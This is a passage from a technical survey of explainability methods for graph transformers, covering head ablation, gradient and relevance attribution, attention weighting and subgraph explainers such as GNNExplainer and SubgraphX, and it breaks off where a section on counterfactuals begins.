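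Some heads matter only when others are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model in which earlier research had identified eight backup heads for one task. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from other heads (AUC 0.60). When the study removed the three main heads first and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown, the AUC rose to 0.94.

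Researchers disagree about why this happens. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads as active only after an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation comes from a connection already present in the intact network, where some heads counteract the output of others. In this account, when the main heads' output shrinks, the opposing heads counteract it less. In both accounts, the effect of removing one head can understate its normal contribution.

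Chakraborty and Minary removed one head at a time, so a low head deviation may mean that the head was irrelevant or that another part of the model compensated for its removal. In GraphGPS, the message-passing branch also remains intact, which could help explain the tiny deviations on MolHIV. They may also be tiny because the loss barely changes when the network is already very confident.

Layer normalisation can also hide the effect of an ablation. If removing a head shrinks a node's vector, normalisation scales up what remains. Graph transformers with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics after training, should not have this problem.

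### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation also has an out-of-distribution problem. A later layer may never have received a vector with one head's output set to zero, so the resulting error may come from the unfamiliar vector rather than the loss of useful information. In the peptide example, removing one GraphGPS head raised the error by more than the model's average test error of 0.25. Zero ablation alone can't show whether that head is very important or whether zeroing it disrupted later layers.

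*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions, including patching, push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate hidden pathways, so that an experiment produces the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that researchers usually can't check this against a known answer, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

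According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), results also depend on the replacement value, the output measure and the reference inputs. Comparing zero and mean ablation and removing random components of similar size would therefore be useful checks on the head deviations in GraphGPS.

*SMolLM* (2026) shows how a control can strengthen the evidence. The study trained small language models to write molecules as strings of characters, in which brackets must match. In the larger of two models, removing one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 points but left ring and valence errors unchanged. That head had the smallest activations of all, and removing the head with the largest activations did no more damage, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the increase in bracket errors.

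### From small tasks to real ones

Synthetic tasks make circuits easier to find because researchers know the correct answer and can guess the intermediate steps. A network that predicts HIV inhibition may instead combine many weak clues, leaving researchers with no known algorithm to look for. A circuit for shortest paths may also be irrelevant to a model such as Graphormer, which receives path lengths as part of its input.

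*When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (2025) proves that, in the model it analyses, $L$ layers can determine whether nodes are connected if no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ steps apart. With two layers, the limit is nine steps. A mechanism that works on small graphs may therefore fail on larger ones, or a network trained on larger graphs may learn a different mechanism.

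Transformers can learn different mechanisms even for similar tasks. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that its transformer predicts shortest paths from distances between learned edge vectors, and contrasts this with an earlier transformer that searched trees step by step through its layers. Neither model is a standard graph transformer, but the difference between them makes it risky to assume that other models have the search-like head described by Shin, Jeong and Han.

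Retraining can also change which head has the largest effect. In the smaller *SMolLM* model, head 3 had the largest effect on bracket errors in two training runs, and head 1 did in another. Researchers therefore need to repeat the search in retrained copies before attributing a circuit to the model's design.

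## Gradient attribution and relevance propagation

Gradient and relevance methods trace one output back through the whole network to score the input nodes directly, whereas head ablation ranks attention heads. Most of these methods need only one backward pass. They also cover parts of the network that attention maps leave out, such as the value vectors and the message-passing branch of GraphGPS.

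### Saliency and gradient × input

Saliency is the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the output $f$ changes when a node's input vector $x_i$ changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert, \qquad R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

An atom can't change gradually from carbon to oxygen, so for molecules the gradient is usually taken with respect to the vector that the network uses to represent each atom.

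Suppose the output is $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ at node 1 and $x_2 = 1$ at node 2. The saliency scores are 3 and 2, so a small change to node 1 would affect the output more than an equal change to node 2. Gradient × input gives 0.3 and −2, which are the nodes' contributions to the output of −1.7. The minus sign shows that node 2 lowered the output.

Both methods use the gradient at a single point, so they fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose a network detects oxygen by calculating $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. In acetic acid, which has two oxygens, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, so the output is 1. Lowering either value slightly leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged. Both gradients are therefore zero, and both methods give each oxygen a score of zero.

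Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, found this failure in 14 message-passing networks whose weights they had set by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif, so the correct explanation follows from the network's rule rather than from a chemist's expectations. When the readout took the maximum over atoms, saliency and gradient × input worked well, although they credited only one copy of a motif if the molecule had several. With a readout that levels off at 1, both methods failed, even though the networks still classified every test molecule correctly.

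Saliency also works better on some trained networks than on others. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* found that saliency's average advantage over random edges was 31 points for the best graph-learning method and 27 for GraphSAGE, but 14 or less for all but one of the others.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the real input $x$ and averaging the gradients along the way:

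$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the oxygen example with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each oxygen gets a score of 0.5. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of steps. *MolLedger* (2026), which presents a graph network for predicting how drugs behave in the body, uses 256. More steps bring the sum of the scores closer to the exact difference but take more computing time.

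A black image is a common baseline for pictures, but graphs have no obvious equivalent. *MolLedger* keeps the molecule's structure and sets every atom's vector to zero. Matuszek and colleagues also use zeros, and they designed their networks so that an atom with zero features can't send or receive messages. Zeroing an atom therefore has the same effect as removing it, and the baseline output is always 0.

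In a graph transformer, an atom with a zero vector still takes a share of the attention, and Graphormer's distance bias still reflects every bond. If the network gives a baseline molecule made of such atoms a 0.4 probability of being an acid, and gives the real molecule 0.9, the atoms' scores add up to 0.5 and explain only the difference. Some of the other 0.4 may come from the molecule's structure, which gets no score because it is the same in the baseline.

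More generally, any feature with the same value in the baseline and the real input gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. This could affect a result in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, by Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026). They trained a graph convolutional network (a message-passing design) to recognise breast cancer from gene activity. Integrated gradients gave a score of 0 to all four known cancer genes they examined and high scores to those genes' neighbours. They interpret this pattern as a signature of disease hubs, but the four genes would also score zero if their input values equalled the baseline. Plain saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave two of the four genes substantial scores.

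Removing the bonds gradually is difficult because a bond either exists or doesn't. Graphormer, for example, has no path length for a molecule with half a bond. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this makes the standard method ill-suited to graphs and propose an adapted version. They report that it highlights important features better on three real node-classification datasets. *Interpreting Graph Transformers for Long-Range Interactions* tries another option on GraphGPS, which is to fade in a mask over the edges.

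The intermediate inputs can also distort the scores. Integrated gradients was the most accurate method on the hand-built networks with the levelling readout, where it ranked the motif's atoms perfectly for most of the 14 motifs. But for one motif, it made mistakes in about 15% of molecules. For another, it ranked a ring carbon above an amino nitrogen in the motif, although the carbon had no effect on the final output. The carbon affected the output only for partly faded molecules near the decision threshold, and the method added up the gradients from those molecules.

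Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network that makes the same predictions on real molecules but contains redundant calculations. In this network, integrated gradients spread the scores well beyond the motif. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in networks where irrelevant atoms contribute more to each sum, which could include networks with global attention, but they didn't test any.

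### Relevance propagation and conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and so on back to the input. In a linear layer, where $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each term:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

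If an output of 4 is the sum of 3, 2 and −1, and has a relevance of 2, the three inputs get relevances of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which also add up to 2. If every layer has this property, called conservation, the scores of the input nodes add up to the network's output. If that output is 0.9, a score of 0.3 means that the method attributes a third of it to that node.

Conservation makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't make them faithful. For example, dividing the output equally among all atoms would conserve the total, whatever the network had learned.

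The choice of LRP rule also matters. Higgins and colleagues applied four rules to the same kind of network, a graph convolutional network with near-perfect accuracy, using artificial data where they knew which nodes carried the signal. When the signal covered several connected nodes, two of the rules put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the right nodes, while the other two put only about 55% to 67% there.

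### Why conservation breaks in a transformer

Ali and colleagues noticed that gradient × input can be written as a relevance rule:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

This let them check separately whether each part of a transformer conserves relevance. Under this rule, a linear layer without a constant term does, but attention heads and layer normalisation don't.

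**Attention heads.** A node affects a head's output through the vector it passes on and also through the attention weights, which depend on the same vector. Let $q_i$ be the attention score of node $i$ before the softmax, $x'$ the vector of the node that attends, and $y$ the head's output for that node. Ali and colleagues show that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + R(x') = R(y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

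The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. It is positive if nodes with larger values also have higher attention scores, which is likely, since the scores depend on those values.

Suppose a node attends to two others whose vectors are the single numbers 2 and 0, and the attention scores are half those numbers, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. Gradient × input gives a score of 1.86 to the first node, 0 to the second and 0.39 to the node that attends. These total 2.25, about 54% more than the output, and the excess of 0.79 is twice the covariance. The explanation would overrepresent a head of this kind and underrepresent one with a negative covariance.

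**Layer normalisation.** Before dividing by the spread, this step adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero. Under gradient × input, the relevance before and after it are related by

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 0.99 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the factor is 1 − 0.99/1.00 = 0.01, so only 1% of the relevance remains. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves even less.

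Summed over a whole vector, gradient × input measures how the output responds when all the vector's numbers grow in proportion. Normalisation removes almost all of that response, because doubling a vector hardly changes its normalised version. The method therefore counts the effect of dividing by the spread as a lack of contribution, even though that division is part of the calculation.

Graphormer's skip connections bypass the normalisation. If 1.0 of a node's relevance should return through the skip connection and 2.0 through the attention branch, gradient × input keeps about 1.02 of the total 3.0. The node's score therefore omits almost all of what it passes on to other nodes in that layer.

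Ali and colleagues observed these losses in practice when they compared the sum of the scores with the output for a text transformer and for the one trained on MNIST digits. For the digits, the gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so a higher output tended to come with a lower sum.

### Treating the weights as constants

The repair leaves the prediction unchanged but treats the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisor as constants when calculating the explanation. Each head and each normalisation then becomes a linear layer, so the basic LRP rule applies. In the attention example, the first node gets 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 and the other two get 0, so the scores match the output.

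The repair takes little programming. A "detach" command in each attention head and normalisation stops gradients from flowing through the terms treated as constants, and ordinary gradient × input on the modified network then gives the repaired scores. On a text model, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for gradient × input without the repair. With the repair, the sums of the scores followed the model's outputs closely but not exactly, probably because bias terms in the linear layers absorb some relevance.

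The repair creates a problem for graph transformers. Graphormer's path lengths and bond features enter through the biases on the attention scores, so they receive no relevance when the attention weights are treated as constants. A bond can contribute to an atom's relevance score only indirectly, for instance because the number of bonds at an atom is part of that atom's input vector. If a network classified molecules by the distance between two oxygens, the atoms' relevance scores could add up exactly to the output even though no relevance was attributed to that distance.

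*Revisiting LRP* (2025) raises a similar objection about transformers in general. It argues that earlier LRP methods ignore positional encodings, which breaks conservation and loses a distinct kind of relevance. It proposes rules that pass relevance to the encodings but doesn't apply them to graph transformers, where this relevance could matter more because the encodings describe the graph.

### Attention weighted by its gradient

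Another group of methods keeps the attention matrices but weights them by how much they affect the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) first uses LRP to assign relevance to every attention weight. It then multiplies this relevance by the weight's gradient, sets negative values to zero, averages over heads and combines the layers much as rollout does.

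Chefer and colleagues developed their own relevance rules because the standard ones can become unstable at skip connections. Suppose a skip connection carries 101 and the branch beside it carries −100, so that the sum is 1. If the sum has a relevance of 1, the basic rule gives 101 to the skip connection and −100 to the branch. These shares add up to 1, but each is at least 100 times as large as the relevance being divided. Chefer and colleagues' normalisation changes them to about 0.502 and 0.498, which also add up to 1, but the branch now has a positive share although it reduced the sum.

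The same three researchers later proposed a simpler version, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), which uses the attention weights $A$ in place of their relevance:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left[\left(A_\ell \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_\ell}\right)^{+}\right], \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_1$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative ones to zero. In the earlier three-node example, the gradients are the amounts that each node would add to the class score at full attention. Multiplying them by node 1's attention weights gave 0.1, −0.4 and 0.6, so setting the negative value to zero leaves scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.6. Unlike raw attention, the method correctly ranks node 3 first, but it no longer shows that node 2 lowered the class score.

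Eggen and colleagues describe such products as a first-order approximation of the output, starting from a baseline where all attention weights are zero. A softmax can never produce that baseline, because its weights sum to one. The gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but in a real network raising one weight lowers others.

*What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?* adapts the approach to molecules written as text, and GraphCAM applies a related method to graphs of tissue images. The chemical models predict numerical properties, so keeping only positive values leaves out the parts of a molecule that lower the predicted value.

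*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) argues that multiplying the layers makes no sense after this weighting. If a network predicts a length in metres, each weighted entry is a contribution in metres. The product of two layers is then in square metres, but GAE adds it to terms in metres.

In practice, the multiplication had little effect on a standard vision transformer. Across 5,000 images, the average weighted entry was about 0.00002, so products of such entries were negligible. Removing image patches in the order given by GAE produced nearly the same results as removing them in the order given by the sum of the weighted matrices. For this model, GAE therefore mainly measures direct contributions in each layer and gives almost no weight to the indirect routes that rollout was designed to trace.

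This changes when input values are large, as Cui and Fan showed with a small artificial linear network. With small inputs, GAE scored one patch about 6% higher than another. They then multiplied all inputs by 10,000, which multiplied the output by the same factor and left each patch's share of the output unchanged. But the products between layers now dominated, and the gap grew to 79%.

They tested no graph models, but their argument also applies to molecules. Changing the unit of a predicted energy from electronvolts to millielectronvolts would multiply the single-layer terms by 1,000 and the two-layer terms by a million, which could change the ranking of the atoms. Small graphs are also more susceptible to this problem because their attention matrices have fewer entries. The vision transformer has 197 tokens, so each matrix has 38,809 entries, while a molecule with 30 atoms and a readout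 node has 961. For the same output, the average entry's share would be about 40 times larger in the molecule.

Cui and Fan propose summing each token's integrated-gradients scores over all layers. They argue that applying integrated gradients only to the input gives some of the credit to the special token used for classification. A readout node in a graph transformer could cause the same problem, though its input score would be zero if the baseline kept its initial vector unchanged. Cui and Fan judge their method only by how closely the scores add up, but Matuszek and colleagues show with hand-built networks that scores can add up and still credit the wrong atoms.

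### The Graphormer tests

Ali and colleagues compared their repaired LRP with GAE, gradient × input and attention readings on two graph datasets. BACE contains 1,522 compounds, labelled by whether they inhibit the enzyme beta-secretase 1. The MNIST superpixel data represent handwritten digits as graphs of neighbouring image patches. The researchers trained a two-layer Graphormer on each dataset, reaching an AUC of 0.835 on BACE and an accuracy of 97.2% on MNIST.

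The table shows the areas under the activation and pruning curves. Higher is better for activation, and lower is better for pruning.

| Method | BACE, activation | MNIST, activation | BACE, pruning | MNIST, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.624 | 0.324 | 1.95 | 69.82 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.620 | 0.862 | 1.99 | 45.82 |
| Attention flow | 0.637 | – | 1.87 | – |
| Rollout | 0.653 | 0.358 | 1.77 | 115.2 |
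| Gradient-weighted attention (GAE) | 0.675 | 0.426 | 1.66 | 59.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.646 | 0.942 | 2.06 | 18.06 |
| LRP, attention repair only | 0.645 | 0.942 | 2.08 | 18.03 |
| LRP, normalisation repair only | 0.702 | 0.947 | 1.65 | 17.55 |
| LRP, both repairs | **0.707** | **0.948** | **1.61** | **17.49** |

LRP with both repairs came first in every column, but the best of the other methods depended on the dataset. On BACE it was GAE, which was close behind LRP in the pruning test. On MNIST it was gradient × input, and GAE was far behind in both tests.

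Several methods did worse than random order. Rollout's pruning error on MNIST was 115.2, compared with 69.82 for random removal, so the patches it ranked lowest were more important than average. On BACE, gradient × input and last-layer attention both had slightly worse pruning scores than random order. Last-layer attention did reasonably well on MNIST, so adding the first layer through rollout made the attention-based explanation much worse there. Ali and colleagues attribute the weak results of attention methods on MNIST to high scores for uninformative background patches.

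Almost all the improvement over gradient × input came from the normalisation repair. The attention repair alone changed the activation scores by at most 0.001 and slightly worsened pruning on BACE. Combined with the normalisation repair, it added 0.005 on BACE and 0.001 on MNIST. The theory is right about the fault in attention heads, but that fault had little effect on the ranking of nodes in these two networks.

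Conservation also mattered less for the ranking than the theory might suggest. On MNIST, gradient × input violated conservation badly but scored 0.942, almost as high as the repaired version. If every node's score shrinks by about the same factor, the total is wrong but the order stays the same, and the activation and pruning tests depend only on the order. An analyst needs conservation to say what share of a prediction an atom accounts for, but may not need it to identify the top five atoms.

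### How far two datasets and one architecture carry

The results are strong evidence against using rollout on the MNIST network and fairly strong evidence that repaired LRP ranks nodes well there. The evidence from BACE is weaker because the best activation score is only 0.083 above random order and 0.032 above GAE, and Ali and colleagues give no error bars. Another training run or another split of the 1,522 compounds could plausibly reorder the methods in the middle of the table.

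MNIST may also favour methods that multiply by the input, because its images, unlike molecules, have a dark background. If the background patches have small input vectors, gradient × input gives them low scores almost regardless of what the network has learned.

The tests used two-layer networks, so they can't show how errors accumulate over the 12 layers of the larger Graphormer. The main benefit came from repairing layer normalisation, so it may not carry over to graph transformers with batch normalisation, whose fixed statistics don't cause the same collapse. GraphGPS also has a message-passing branch that needs its own relevance rules. The tests left out integrated gradients and the subgraph methods designed for graphs, so they don't show that repaired LRP is better than those. Because the removal procedure for path lengths is unclear, some of the measured effects could come from inconsistent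 inputs.

Tests on data other than graphs also support LRP. In the same study, LRP with both repairs came first on all seven text datasets, in both the activation and pruning tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also found LRP the most faithful method for each of three transformers that process gene activity in cells, when tested by masking genes. But those models don't take a graph as input, and neither study addresses how to score bonds.

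### Later rules for attention

Later research on other transformers has revisited whether attention weights should be treated as constants. AttnLRP (2024) divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that AttnLRP performed better than the version by Ali and colleagues in AttnLRP's original evaluation, and that its softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. One justification for this is that a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so some of the relevance belongs to the operation itself.

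Other papers found advantages in treating the attention weights as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. It also found that not propagating relevance through the softmax brought the scores closer to the effects of leaving out one token at a time, especially in the middle and later layers. In vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) measured relevance retention of 0.82 with constant weights and 0.29 with AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, although AttnLRP's treatment located objects better on one model.

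In graph transformers, this trade-off also affects whether relevance can reach the graph's structure. A rule that sends relevance through the softmax could pass some of it to Graphormer's distance bias and from there to paths and bonds, which is impossible when the attention weights are treated as constants. Such a rule might therefore reveal structural reasons for a prediction while producing scores that no longer add up. None of these comparisons tests that possibility, and none repeats the Graphormer ranking. *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends LRP to networks that process the 3D positions of atoms, a different family of graph models.

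### When attribution methods disagree

Even in networks without attention, the best method can depend on the kind of evidence the network uses. Higgins and colleagues compared saliency, integrated gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the graph, on artificial gene networks. When a single gene determined the label, saliency ranked it first every time, while integrated gradients and LRP did so 70% of the time. When the signal spread through a cascade of genes, integrated gradients and LRP put 78% and 77% of their scores on the right genes, while saliency and GNNExplainer put about 50% there.

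These were graph convolutional networks with perfect accuracy, but a network can classify a cascade correctly from two or three of its genes, so the lower figure for saliency doesn't necessarily mean it is unfaithful. The comparison suggests that the ranking of methods might change between BACE and MNIST because the evidence takes different forms in the two datasets.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) later tested attention-based networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one stop at a time. The networks use either a plain transformer encoder or UniMP, a graph encoder that also uses attention. Afifi applied plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input, and grouped the scores by type of feature.

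For the plain transformer, gradients gave about 60% of the total attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients ranked time windows first, with more than 40%. For the UniMP encoders, both methods ranked customer locations first. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to features describing the current state of the route. The three methods could therefore give a dispatcher three different explanations of why the transformer chose the same stop.

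Some of this disagreement follows from the formulas. A plain gradient depends on the unit of each feature, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours makes the gradient for time 60 times smaller. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, which cancels the effect of the unit. The plain gradients may therefore favour capacity and demand partly because of how the data were scaled.

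Afifi also compared each trained network with a copy that had random weights. The test perturbs the customers with the highest scores and records how often the chosen stop changes. If the stop changes about as often in the random copy, the scores reflect the architecture rather than anything the network has learned. The graph encoders did better than the plain transformer on this test, which is some evidence that attributions can capture learned behaviour in attention-based graph models. The test doesn't show which of the three methods gives the right reason for a particular stop.

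## Subgraph and counterfactual explanations

Attribution methods score nodes or edges, but the analyst must decide which of them belong together. Subgraph methods search for a small part of the graph that supports the prediction, and counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that alters it. Researchers designed the best-known of these methods for message-passing networks, where the limited reach of the layers keeps the search small. Global attention removes this limit. It can also remove an edge's direct effect on the calculation, and these methods need that effect to test whether the edge matters.

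### GNNExplainer: a mask for each prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph $G_S$ that shares the most information with the network's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one that gives the least uncertain prediction when used as the network's only input. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this objective captures sufficiency. The objective doesn't test whether the prediction would survive without the subgraph.

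A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible sets of edges, too many to try one by one. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

$$\min_M\ -\log P\big(y \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(M)$$

$A_c$ lists the edges around the node, $M$ is the learned mask, and $\sigma$ maps the mask's entries to values between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class $y$ it originally predicted, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly larger explanations are penalized. Another penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and a cut-off then removes edges with low weights. The method can also learn a similar mask for node features.

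Suppose a network gives acetic acid a 0.90 probability of being an acid, and the mask is chosen to minimize the negative natural log of that probability plus a penalty of 0.05 for each bond kept. Keeping all three bonds gives a total of 0.105 + 0.15 = 0.255. If dropping the bond to the methyl carbon lowers the probability to 0.88, the total falls to 0.128 + 0.10 = 0.228, so the mask drops that bond. If dropping the hydroxyl bond as well lowers the probability to 0.50, the total rises to 0.693 + 0.05 = 0.743, so the mask keeps that bond.

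During the search, most bonds have intermediate weights, which did not occur in the network's training data. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes a related "introduced evidence" problem, in which a soft mask itself adds information to the input. The objective also has many local minima, so separate runs can end with different masks.

When explaining message-passing networks on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, GNNExplainer matched the motifs 17.1% better on average than gradient and attention baselines, and 43.0% better on the hardest dataset. These figures measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

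The method relies on the observation that a node's computation graph "fully determines all the information the GNN uses". In a message-passing network, this graph extends only as many steps from the node as there are layers, so implementations extract that neighbourhood before learning the mask. Under global attention, doing this would discard nodes that may have influenced the prediction, so the analyst has to keep the whole graph. This is practical for a molecule but computationally demanding for a large citation network.

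It is harder to decide what the mask should multiply. In a message-passing network, a weight of 0.3 on an edge scales down the messages along it. In GraphGPS, the same weight would affect only the message-passing branch, and global attention would still connect the two nodes. Graphormer has no messages to scale, and a partial bond has no defined path length, which is also a problem for integrated gradients. An analyst could instead mask pairs of nodes in the attention matrices, but most of the mask entries would then be for pairs without an edge.

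In GraphGPS, the size penalty could also produce an empty explanation. If attention and the positional encodings are enough to preserve the prediction without any messages, the total loss is lowest when every edge weight is zero. The result would correctly show that the messages weren't needed, but it wouldn't show which nodes or structures were.

Ying and colleagues also expect the explanation of a node's prediction to be a small connected subgraph, because an edge that isn't connected to the node can't affect it. Under global attention, such an edge can affect the node, so the explanation may include two distant groups of atoms.

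### PGExplainer: a trained mask predictor

GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for many graphs. It takes the vectors that the original network computed for the two ends of an edge and returns a score:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

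For a node prediction, the input also includes the vector of the node being explained, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another.

Training alternates between sampling a mask and correcting the predictor. The weight of an edge in a sampled mask is

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. PGExplainer runs the original network on the masked graph, compares the result with the original prediction and adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference. Penalties again favour small masks with weights near 0 or 1.

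An edge with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of being selected when the temperature is close to zero. At a temperature of 2, the same edge has a weight of 0.73 when $\epsilon = 0.5$. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 5 to 2 during training, because low temperatures can hinder optimisation. Their sampled graphs therefore still contained many edges with fractional weights, which reduces the advantage over GNNExplainer's soft masks.

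PGExplainer explained new cases up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting its training time. In tests on three-layer message-passing networks, its overlap with planted or chemically expected motifs was up to 24.7% higher than the best competing method's for graph predictions and up to 13.0% higher for node predictions.

For node predictions, PGExplainer makes the same neighbourhood assumption as GNNExplainer. It also depends on the neighbourhood less obviously, through the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$. In a shallow message-passing network, the vectors of a nitro group describe the group and its surroundings, so the predictor can learn to recognise the group in other molecules. Under global attention, these vectors can also contain information from every other atom, so the same group may have different vectors in each molecule. The predictor might then need more training examples, or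 it might learn to read the predicted class from the vectors instead of locating the evidence. A comparison on held-out molecules could test this.

PGExplainer also has GNNExplainer's masking problem when the model uses global attention. A good score for a bond is of little use in training if the network has no place to apply a partially weighted bond.

### SubgraphX: tree search and Shapley values

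*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs instead of using soft masks. SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, together with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. Each sequence of removals is a path through a search tree and ends when the subgraph is small enough.

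The method can't follow every path, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. At each step, it chooses the removal with the highest value of

$$Q + \lambda R\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C}$$

$Q$ is the average score of the final subgraphs the search has reached through this removal, and $R$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal immediately produces. $C$ counts how often the search has chosen this removal, and the sum counts all choices made from the same subgraph. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried, but the average score matters more as the counts grow. After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the best final subgraph.

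The score is a Shapley value, which treats the subgraph as one player and each remaining node as another. It is a fixed-weight average of how much the subgraph adds to the output when combined with different sets of the other nodes.

A subgraph of acetic acid might consist of the carboxyl carbon and the hydroxyl oxygen. Without it, a model might give an "acid" probability of 0.10, whichever other atoms are present. With it, the probability might be 0.50, or 0.90 if the carbonyl oxygen is also present, and the methyl carbon might have no effect. The subgraph would then add 0.40 without the carbonyl oxygen and 0.80 with it. Its Shapley value would be the average, 0.60, which includes part of the credit for the extra increase when the subgraph and the carbonyl oxygen are both present.

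To save time, SubgraphX includes only players within L steps of the subgraph, where L is the number of layers in the network, and sets the features of all other nodes to zero. If a similar partner atom in a larger molecule lay beyond that limit, its features would always be zero, and the subgraph would score 0.40 instead of 0.60. Distant nodes have little opportunity to interact before the readout in a message-passing network, but global attention lets them interact in the first layer. The shortcut can therefore miss the long-range combinations that global attention is meant to capture.

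The repair is to include every node as a player. Yuan and colleagues ran this version as a comparison on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each:

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX, nearby players | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| Tree search, all players | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 (after 362 of training) | 0.18 |

The version with all players took 11 times as long, mostly because it used 1,000 samples per Shapley value instead of 100. Taking 14 minutes per explanation may be acceptable for a few molecules, but hardly for a dataset of thousands. The similar fidelity scores support the shortcut for message-passing networks but provide little evidence about its effect under global attention.

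SubgraphX needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it is easier to transfer to a graph transformer than a method that needs gradients through a mask. But its published tests cover only GCN, GAT and GIN. It had the best fidelity in five of six experiments and scored slightly below PGExplainer in the sixth.

The method would still have two limitations. It evaluates only connected subgraphs, which are easier to read but can't represent evidence from two distant regions. Like integrated gradients with a zero baseline, it also zeroes node features without removing edges, so it would give no subgraph credit for a ring that the transformer detects from path lengths.

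### Counterfactuals: the smallest change

*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) states the search for a counterfactual as

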